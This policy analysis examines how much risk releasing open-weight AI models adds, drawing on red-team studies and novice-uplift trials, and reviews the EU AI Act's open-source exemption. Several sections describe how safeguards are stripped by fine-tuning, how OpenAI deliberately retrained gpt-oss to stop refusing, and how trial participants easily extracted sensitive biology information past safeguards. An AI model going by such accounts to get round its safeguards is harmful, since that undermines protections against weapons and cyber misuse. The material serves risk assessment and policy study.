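Public weights help attackers as well as auditors, and how much they help attackers depends on the threat. The evidence is strongest for sexual images made with open image generators. Evidence on cyberattacks is changing quickly, and evidence on biological weapons is still indirect.

### What changes when weights are public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart. More people can get them, users can adapt them more freely, and they can run on the user's own hardware. The developer can't withdraw them and can't see what people do with them. The same property can help and harm. Running a model locally, for example, lets a hospital use it without sending patient records to another company, but also lets a fraudster use it without anyone reading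 the requests.

Kapoor and colleagues mention that developers could keep some oversight through the hosting companies that many people use to run open-weight models. These companies know which models they are running and could help the developer with monitoring. Bengio and colleagues point out, however, that the developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee that users will adopt an update, so products built on the old version keep its flaws.

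Safeguards inside the model don't last long either. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. An attacker only has to download one. People also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which harmless fine-tuning did this, often without standard tests detecting it.

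The misuse risk that a public release adds is the difference between what attackers can do with the released model and what they could do without it. Closed models can also be misused. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, and that someone who stole a closed model's weights could misuse them as freely as published ones. As of December 2025, the researchers knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

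### Whether data, code and documentation add risk

Training code adds little for an attacker who already has the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) observes that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and skill to continue for thousands more. Someone who has the code but not the weights would have to pay for training, which costs millions of dollars for a model like Olmo 3, while finished models are free to download. Intermediate checkpoints may come from before the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but they add little if versions without refusals are already online.

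Documentation can be more sensitive, because a developer who explains how it tested a model for dangerous abilities may also reveal how to bring them out. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which describes OpenAI's attempts to make gpt-oss dangerous. They published the results and a general account of the method but not the altered weights, because they judged that the value of being open about the process outweighed the remaining risk. A developer can usually do the same, since it can report the result of a test of weapons knowledge without publishing the questions and answers.

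Training data is the component most likely to add serious risk of its own, although only a small part of it is hazardous. Most pretraining text comes from web pages that an attacker could find anyway. A set of dangerous biology texts that someone has already picked out is more useful to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, built a filter to remove such texts from a public collection. They released their models and code but, as a precaution, held back the documents the filter removed. Those documents were already in the public collection, so the main effect was that an attacker would have to search for them.

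That sorting is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for WMDP, a set of documents and test questions built as a fairly harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge. They suggest that an attacker who wants to retrain a model may find good data harder to get than computing power. A developer that published a well-organised set of texts on dangerous pathogens would remove that obstacle for people misusing any open-weight model, including those from other developers.

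A fully open developer that leaves such texts out of training can publish all of its training data without publishing those texts.

### Marginal risk in six steps

A model that can describe a dangerous virus may only be repeating an encyclopedia. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose measuring marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what people can already do with closed models and other tools. Their method has six steps, which they apply to sexual deepfakes as follows:

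1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Individuals and online groups use image tools to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. The victims include public figures and people the makers know.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People have long made such pictures in Photoshop and later used face-swapping tools. Users of one bot on the messaging service Telegram made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
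3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can limit the spread of the pictures, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates their removal across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. People can adapt an open image model to depict a specific person, and once they share the result, others need little skill to use it. A closed developer can enforce limits on such requests, but users of an open model can easily get around them.
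5. Ask how easily society can defend itself against the added risk. Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, so it is generally too late to stop them from spreading. Authorities and platforms can still act against the pictures and against models made specifically to produce them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if every future model had strong safeguards, people would still have the old ones, and they could share pictures on small or encrypted platforms.

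Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open image models add considerable risk of non-consensual intimate imagery, and they cite several incidents in which people used them to harm real victims. Bengio and colleagues describe the misuse of AI for such imagery as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe it is remains limited.

Better disclosure would not have protected these victims. Even if a developer published the training data, the code and a long model card, people could still adapt the weights to depict a classmate. Safety rules that apply only to the most capable models would not have helped either, because the image generators involved were small enough to run at home.

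The method gives a different answer for software flaws, where Kapoor and colleagues judged in February 2024 that open models added little risk. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, defenders could use the same models to fix the flaws, and there was no known case of malicious users automating the search with an open model.

The 2024 marginal-risk assessment needs revisiting. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and reports in *Open-weight models* that it turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Because researchers ran the test, it shows what attackers could do, not how often they do it. But marginal-risk assessments go out of date, and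 a law that relied on the 2024 one would now be relying on old evidence.

Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out part of the analysis. On their own, those six couldn't show that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. The method itself doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and it can't be used to assess a threat that nobody has thought of.

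### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing harmful requests, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. Most developers who test an open-weight model before release instead measure how often it refuses harmful requests.

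The released model's refusals hid much of its capability. It scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it always refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20%, and the altered model scored higher than they did. Overall, though, the altered model was about as capable as models that people could already use.

| Compared with | Biology | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
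| OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the rest; about equal on four outside tests | Equal or worse on every test |
| Open-weight rivals | Generally the most capable, usually by a small margin | Not tested |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No human baseline |

In the hardest cyber tests, which simulated attacks on small networks, every model scored zero without hints. The extra training hardly helped. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks and usually failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

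Under OpenAI's internal threshold, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create a known threat. OpenAI had classed o3 below this level, and its Safety Advisory Group judged that the altered gpt-oss was below it too. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but wouldn't substantially advance what open models could do. This conclusion contributed to the decision to release it.

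Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with open-weight rivals they hadn't retrained, so they probably underestimated what attackers could get from the rivals and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. Other weaknesses would bias that estimate downward. The training data for the attacks was limited, the software around the model was simple, and a more inventive attacker might have done better. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the real tasks.

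Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its model against a standard that keeps changing, using its own rules and without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. The non-profit SecureBio helped run four of OpenAI's biology tests, but OpenAI chose the threshold and made the release decision.

The more serious problem is that the baseline shifts with each release. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk beyond the last one, while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering absolute risk as well, and Bengio and colleagues give a similar warning. The table shows how this could happen, using scores from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability.

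| Open-weight release | Date | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142.2 | |
| Qwen3-235B (updated) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 3.4 |

Each gain is small enough to be partly measurement error, but together they total more than nine points in eleven months, slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The last model in the table also scores above o3, at 147.3, which OpenAI had used as its reference point for gpt-oss. The result for gpt-oss therefore can't replace a test of later models, although the index measures general ability and doesn't prove that Kimi K2.6 is more dangerous in biology.

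### What AI adds for a novice in a laboratory

Scores on written tests are weak evidence of whether AI helps people make biological weapons, because making a virus takes hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps with such work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual classifiers that block dangerous biology questions.

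The participants attempted five tasks that represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor or written procedures. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the main measure could easily be due to chance. The difference in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) was close to statistical significance, and it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. The group with AI also got further on average, and more of its members had reached the next stage at 21 of the 22 points that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible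 range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

This is reassuring, but less so than the headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It also left out several parts of a real attempt:

- Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so the trial didn't measure whether AI would help someone obtain them.
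- They did the steps as separate tasks and never had to combine them into one project.
- They were novices, and many used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded an image for the AI to look at.
- The models dated from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial didn't include open-weight models either, but it is still relevant to them. An attacker using an open release has roughly the equivalent of a model without classifiers, and by April 2026 Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch AI's general index than any of the main models available when the trial began. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of how much an open-weight model from early 2026 would have helped a beginner. It can't show how much one would have helped a trained biologist, or how much the stronger models released since then would help.

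AI had a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had worked without AI. The study had only 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written tasks. The two results are compatible if people need both knowledge and practical skill, and AI helps less with the skill.

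Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. If the safeguards on closed models stop few people, releasing an equally capable open model adds little risk, but it adds more as those safeguards improve. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

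### How far open models trail closed ones

The added risk also depends on how soon open-weight models match the best closed models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated this lag at under a year. More specific estimates are shorter and differ by subject.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind closed models on general ability. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months. For cyberattacks, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer tasks. That is a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI, the American testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models.

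| Estimate | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture-assembly images | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

The latest estimate, from October 2026, concerns GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The two cyber estimates come from different tests, so the higher number doesn't mean that the gap grew between July and October. The gap in general ability has been a matter of months since late 2025, with no clear sign that it is steadily shrinking.

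A single figure for how far a model trails the frontier can mislead, because the model may be close in ordinary work and some months behind in a dangerous skill. Kimi K3 is an example. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot published 35 benchmark comparisons when it announced K3 in July 2026. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, though Moonshot chose the benchmarks. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic most of its growth. But in the British and American government test in July, K3 was clearly behind the leading closed models at attacking software.

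When open models lag well behind closed ones, the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse of a new ability and limit access to it, while defenders fix weaknesses before the ability reaches a model that nobody monitors. For example, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag of six or seven months would have given defenders until about October or November. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the narrower gap leaves cyber defenders less time.

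A shorter lag also makes marginal risk harder to estimate. The developer of an open model that is a year behind can look at how people have misused closed models of similar ability. That record doesn't exist for an open model that is level with closed ones, so its developer has to rely on pre-release tests. These tests therefore become more valuable as the gap closes, which is also when skipping them would save a developer the most time in the race to catch up.

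### The defensive case for open weights

A narrow gap also helps defenders, because they can download the models too. More than 200 companies and organisations made this argument in a letter of 24 July 2026, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), though much of the letter is about American competitiveness. The signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, as well as security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

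The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Open weights let many separate teams find and repair flaws. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and when a society depends on a few of them, a failure in any one can do widespread damage. The signatories concede that developers lose control over released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

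The letter gives no figures, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports at least one practical example, in which Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated and says that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

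A well-staffed software company can use an open model to find flaws in its software before attackers do, and may prefer a model it can run privately during an attack. But a hospital with old equipment and two technicians can't repair its systems that quickly. Even after a developer fixes a flaw, users can remain at risk. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, the developers had already fixed the flaws, but users were still exposed until the update arrived.

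The argument is also much stronger for cyberattacks than for other threats. Running an image generator doesn't help the victim of a sexual deepfake. A public health agency might use AI to design a vaccine, but making and distributing it would take far longer than copying a file. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable only when a mistake can be corrected, and a release of weights can't be undone.

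### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

If safeguards added after training are easy to remove, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about biological threats.

Their filter first flagged the documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, which were about 8% of the pretraining documents. The stronger version of the method removed all of them. In the weaker version, a small classifier rechecked some of them so that harmless biology could stay in the later stage of training. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

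The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary ones on general knowledge, and much worse on the hazardous biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights). Earlier defences, which developers add after training, had usually failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid one of those defences but had no such effect on the filtered models.

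The protection has clear limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in front of it, for example through a search tool. A second defence, added after training, reduced this, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.
- Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two processors, and they expect a determined attacker to be limited more by data than by computing.
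- The models were small and no match for leading ones. Nobody knows from this experiment whether a model the size of Kimi K3 could work out the missing facts from the rest of biology.
- The tests were multiple-choice questions about substitute knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer on the original test scored 46%, so the team had to remove questions that models could guess.

Filtering training data also seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite other research in which removing toxic text didn't reliably stop models from producing it. Their own tests covered only biology. Knowledge useful for cyberattacks would probably be harder to filter out, because much of it is ordinary programming.

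OpenAI's experience suggests that filtering out only some hazardous training data may not make a model much safer. When training gpt-oss, the company removed some hazardous text and roughly halved the weight given to several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found no substantial difference in biology. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it filtered its data even if the filtering did little to make the model safer.

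According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers mentioned filtering in 2025, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked that it worked. People with the weights can test whether the filtering worked themselves by trying to restore the removed knowledge.

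## Which openness the EU AI Act rewards

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer who publishes a model's weights under an open licence can skip some of the paperwork required of closed developers. It doesn't need to publish training data or training code to qualify. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) contain the exemption, and recitals 102 to 104 in the Act's preamble describe its purpose and limits. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these provisions. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

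### Three duties lifted, two kept

The Act places five basic duties on developers who offer a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they are based. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as offering it. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

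| Duty | What the developer must do | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Record how it trained and tested the model, with the results, and give this to the authorities on request | Exempt |
| Documentation for downstream firms | Give companies that build on the model the information they need to use it | Exempt |
| EU representative | Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Exempt |
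| Copyright policy | Adopt a policy for following EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs | Not exempt |
| Training-content summary | Publish a summary of the training data | Not exempt |

The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption. The first is that open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. The second is that, under Recital 102, they "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness" if their weights and information on their architecture and usage are public. Under this wording, publishing those items counts as transparency, so a developer doesn't have to show that outsiders learned anything else.

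The Commission concedes that an open licence may reveal little about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law, so it keeps the last two duties in the table. An open licence doesn't reveal how the developer tested the model either, but the Act lifts the duty to document that. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines, the technical documentation also covers the training process, the computing resources and the energy used. Outsiders can't work out most of this from the weights.

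The exemption doesn't limit the Commission's powers to request information and evaluate models, but an exempt developer may have no documentation ready to send.

### What counts as open

To qualify, a developer must meet conditions on the licence, on payment and on what it publishes.

The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the developer loses the whole exemption. The Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

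- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on redistributing the model or its components
- a requirement for extra permission once a product passes a certain number of users
- a requirement to buy a separate commercial licence for particular uses

A licence may still require users to credit the developer or to share their modified versions on similar terms. It may also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular groups. A narrow ban on weapons work could therefore be acceptable under the Act, but not under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. For safety reasons, developers may also verify who is downloading a model, but they may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

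The payment condition is wider than a ban on selling the model, as the Commission's examples show.

| Counts as monetisation | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Free academic use but paid commercial use, or payment above a certain scale | Optional paid support |
| Support or maintenance that users must buy to get access | Paid premium versions with extra features or tools |
| Access only through the developer's own site, with fees or paid advertising | Transactions between microenterprises |
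| Collecting personal data from users, unless strictly for the model's security and without commercial gain | Unrelated commercial services |

A company can therefore give away a basic model to attract customers for a better one and keep the exemption.

Finally, the developer must publish the weights and enough information about the architecture and usage for others to run, change and share the model. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product. A thorough model card could provide this. The developer can withhold the training data, training code, intermediate checkpoints and safety test records.

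For a downstream firm, this public information replaces much of the documentation it would otherwise receive. The firm mainly loses information about where the training data came from and how the developer selected it, which the public summary only partly covers. The authorities lose more, because the usage information doesn't have to cover how the developer trained the model or tested it for danger.

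### The systemic-risk cut-off

Developers can't use the exemption for a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. They must carry out all five basic duties and several safety duties. The safety duties include adversarial testing, assessing and reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient grounds for excusing such a model.

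The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) cites an Epoch AI count of 25 models above that threshold in February 2025. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which may happen before training ends.

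In the notification, the developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the computing used. It can't argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the safety duties, not a reason to lift them. The duties apply while the Commission reviews the argument. Because the standard for "most advanced" changes, a model only slightly above 10^25 may have a stronger case as newer models overtake it. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the class, and a developer that meets the other conditions could then use the exemption.

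The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The developer has to wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

How a developer counts its computing can determine whether it crosses the threshold. The total includes computing used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, even data the developer later discards, but excludes computing used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. A developer close to the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. This is a rare case in which the EU rules reward open data, though the Commission's only stated reason for the exclusion is that such data may be hard to tell apart from other public data.

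People who adapt an open model rarely take on any of these duties. The Commission normally treats them as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount, so someone who uploads a version without safeguards would usually fall outside the rules for model providers.

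### The separate rule for open-source systems

Article 2(12) covers AI systems, such as a finished chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. The Act doesn't apply to an open-source system unless it is high-risk, involves a prohibited practice, or falls under Article 50, which includes labelling rules for chatbots and generated content. The law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exception "surprisingly limited". Osborne points out that it exempts only systems with minimal or no risk, which had no duties under the Act anyway.

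One of the prohibited practices matters for open image generators. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that lack reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible.

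This ban applies to small open systems as well as large closed ones. It may not cover some of the tools used to make sexual deepfakes, because a system without safeguards breaks the rule only if it can produce the images without "significant technical modification". Regulators will have to decide whether adapting an open image model to depict a particular victim counts as significant. The amending law's preamble says that the corrections expected after misuse depend partly on how the provider released the system, such as by open-sourcing it.

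A rule on high-risk products could still require some of the documentation that the exemption waives. Article 25(4) requires suppliers to agree in writing with the maker of a high-risk system on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs. It excuses suppliers of open-source tools and components other than general-purpose models. A company that built gpt-oss-120b into software for screening job applicants could therefore need an agreement with OpenAI, even though it can download the model without contacting OpenAI. The Digital Omnibus kept this distinction and postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

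### How the four releases fare

Two of the four example releases appear to qualify. The table gives the likely result for each, with a rough estimate of the computing used to train it.

| Release | Licence condition | Training computation (estimate) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Met: Apache 2.0 | 2 × 10^24 | Exempt from three duties |
| gpt-oss-120b | Met: Apache 2.0 | 3 × 10^24 | Exempt from three duties |
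| Llama 4 | Not met: limit on users | 2 to 4 × 10^24 | Not exempt |
| Kimi K3 | Not met: revenue clause | 0.8 to 1.7 × 10^25 | Not exempt, and possibly in the systemic-risk class |

For Olmo 3.1, Ai2 published everything the exemption requires and much more. Its figures imply about 1.5 million processor-hours of training. Assuming each processor can perform about 10^15 operations a second and averaged 40% of that speed, the total would be about a fifth of the systemic-risk threshold. Even at full speed, it would be about half.

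Ai2 might not need the exemption, because it is a non-profit research institute and the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. That can include free models, but the Commission says in its guidelines that models trained by non-commercial groups purely for research are not representative of those the Act should cover. Olmo's licence allows commercial use, however, so Ai2 can't be certain it falls outside the rules.

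OpenAI's licence for **gpt-oss-120b** passes, and the model card covers the architecture, capabilities and limitations. The card reports 2.1 million processor-hours of training, or about 3 × 10^24 operations on the same assumptions. OpenAI would have to add any computing it used to generate unpublished training text. Outsiders can't estimate that amount because the data is private.

Meta's limit of 700 million monthly users for Llama 4 is almost exactly the Commission's example of a disqualifying user threshold. Meta also refuses to license its multimodal models in the EU, which conflicts with the requirement that anyone be able to use the model. It collects personal information before download, which could count as monetisation unless the only purpose is to protect the model.

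The two Llama 4 models that Meta released, Scout and Maverick, each use 17 billion parameters to process a token. Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion. Multiplying six by the parameters and the tokens gives about 4 × 10^24 operations for Scout and 2 × 10^24 for Maverick. This estimate excludes computation by a larger model that Meta used to help train them, some of which the Commission might count.

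Because Llama 4 came out before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply. Meta might argue that it never offered the model in the EU. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company later brings the model into the EU as part of its own product, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. But Meta's exclusion isn't complete, because its policy lets people in the EU use products that other companies build on its multimodal models. Meta would also count as offering Llama 4 in the EU if it used the model in one of its own products there.

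Moonshot's Kimi K3 fails the test because of its revenue clause for companies that sell access to hosted models. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms includes both separate commercial licences and payment above a certain scale. The clause will affect few users, but one such restriction disqualifies the whole release.

The estimate of K3's training compute is the least certain. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, used 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters, about 90 billion, training it on the same amount of data would take about 8 × 10^24 operations. Training it on twice as much data would take about 1.7 × 10^25. Moonshot's own records would show whether K3 is above the threshold. If it is below, the Commission could still consider designating it because of its abilities.

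These results don't follow the openness scores. With all dimensions weighted equally, Olmo 3.1 scored more than twice as high as gpt-oss-120b, but both get the same relief. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b but gets none. Mistral Large 3 ranked below Llama 4 in the European Open Source AI Index, but it meets the licence condition and Llama 4 doesn't.

### Whether the exemption invites open-washing

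These results support the complaint that the EU rewards developers for publishing weights with a suitable licence and largely ignores the rest of the release. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, discuss how companies could exploit this. They use the word "avoision" for conduct that complies with the wording of a law but defeats its purpose. In their view, the exemption is a bargain in which developers should contribute something useful to others in return for lighter regulation. A company could break that bargain in several ways:

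- It could withhold documentation or parts of the technology, or restrict access with sign-up forms and licence terms.
- It could release a model that costs too much for most people to run.
- It could leave out safety classifiers, watermarking systems or other tools that European companies need to use the model.
- It could give a model away to weaken competitors, or to get free work from outside developers that it can use in its own products.

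Yew and colleagues present these mostly as predictions. They acknowledge that little such behaviour had been documented under the AI Act when they wrote, and they rely largely on comparisons with other industries. Their paper appeared a month before the guidelines, when they could still object that the Act didn't define a free and open-source licence. The Commission has since ruled out user thresholds and research-only licences, and it accepts sign-up checks only as reasonable safety measures.

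If Moonshot dropped its revenue clause, K3 would meet the licence condition even though few people have the hardware to run it. The Commission requires enough public information for others to use a model, but it doesn't consider whether they can afford to run it. But cost alone is a poor test of bad faith, because a very capable model may be expensive to run whatever its developer intends, and smaller companies can rent access from a host.

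A defender of the exemption can reply that the Commission doesn't claim an open licence reveals the training data, and that open-weight developers must still publish the same data summary as closed ones. Requiring developers to release the full data would also exclude nearly every widely used open-weight model, including gpt-oss-120b, so the exemption would do less to encourage such releases.

That reply is sound for copyright and basic facts about the data, but it doesn't justify excusing a developer that publishes its weights from documenting how it tested the model.

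### Whether the relief is worth having

Some open-source supporters complain instead that the exemption doesn't do enough. Osborne writes that the open-source exemptions "are not blank cheques" and notes that developers of systemic-risk models get no relief. inno3's *Open Source and AI* says that the Act's wording reflects a narrow view of what open source means for AI.

The value of the exemption depends on who uses it. OpenAI already has to document its closed models and appoint a representative for them, so exempting gpt-oss-120b saves it little. A small foreign laboratory with one model could save more, because it would otherwise have to appoint a representative in the EU and keep two sets of documents up to date while the model is in use.

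Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or raise development costs by up to 17%. These estimates cover the whole Act, not just the three duties the exemption lifts. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a data summary, and they still bear the cost of finding out whether the exemption applies.

The exemption may be too small to change Moonshot's behaviour. Dropping the revenue clause would free Moonshot from two documentation duties and the need for a representative, provided K3 isn't in the systemic-risk class. But Moonshot would lose the chance to charge large hosting companies, and that revenue could easily be worth more than the exemption. Meta faces a similar choice over its user threshold. The exemption may therefore mostly benefit developers who had already chosen a permissive licence for other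 reasons.

The two complaints also partly offset each other, because a company has little reason to exploit an exemption that saves it little. Expanding the exemption to cover the data summary or the safety duties would help genuine open-source projects, but it would also give companies more reason to make a token release.

### ESM3 and specialised models

Some models may escape the Act's safety duties without using the open-source exemption. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of biological models that process a protein's sequence, structure and function. A user can describe part of a protein and the model fills in the rest, which could help design a vaccine or, potentially, a more dangerous pathogen. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The larger versions,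 with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, are available only through an API with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They therefore think its developer should be required to assess and reduce the risk of misuse.

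The Act's definition of a general-purpose model makes it hard to place ESM3 in the systemic-risk class, because only general-purpose models can belong to it. Under the Commission's usual test, a general-purpose model must generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 works with proteins. The Commission's examples of models outside the definition also include models of physical systems that can perform only a narrow set of tasks.

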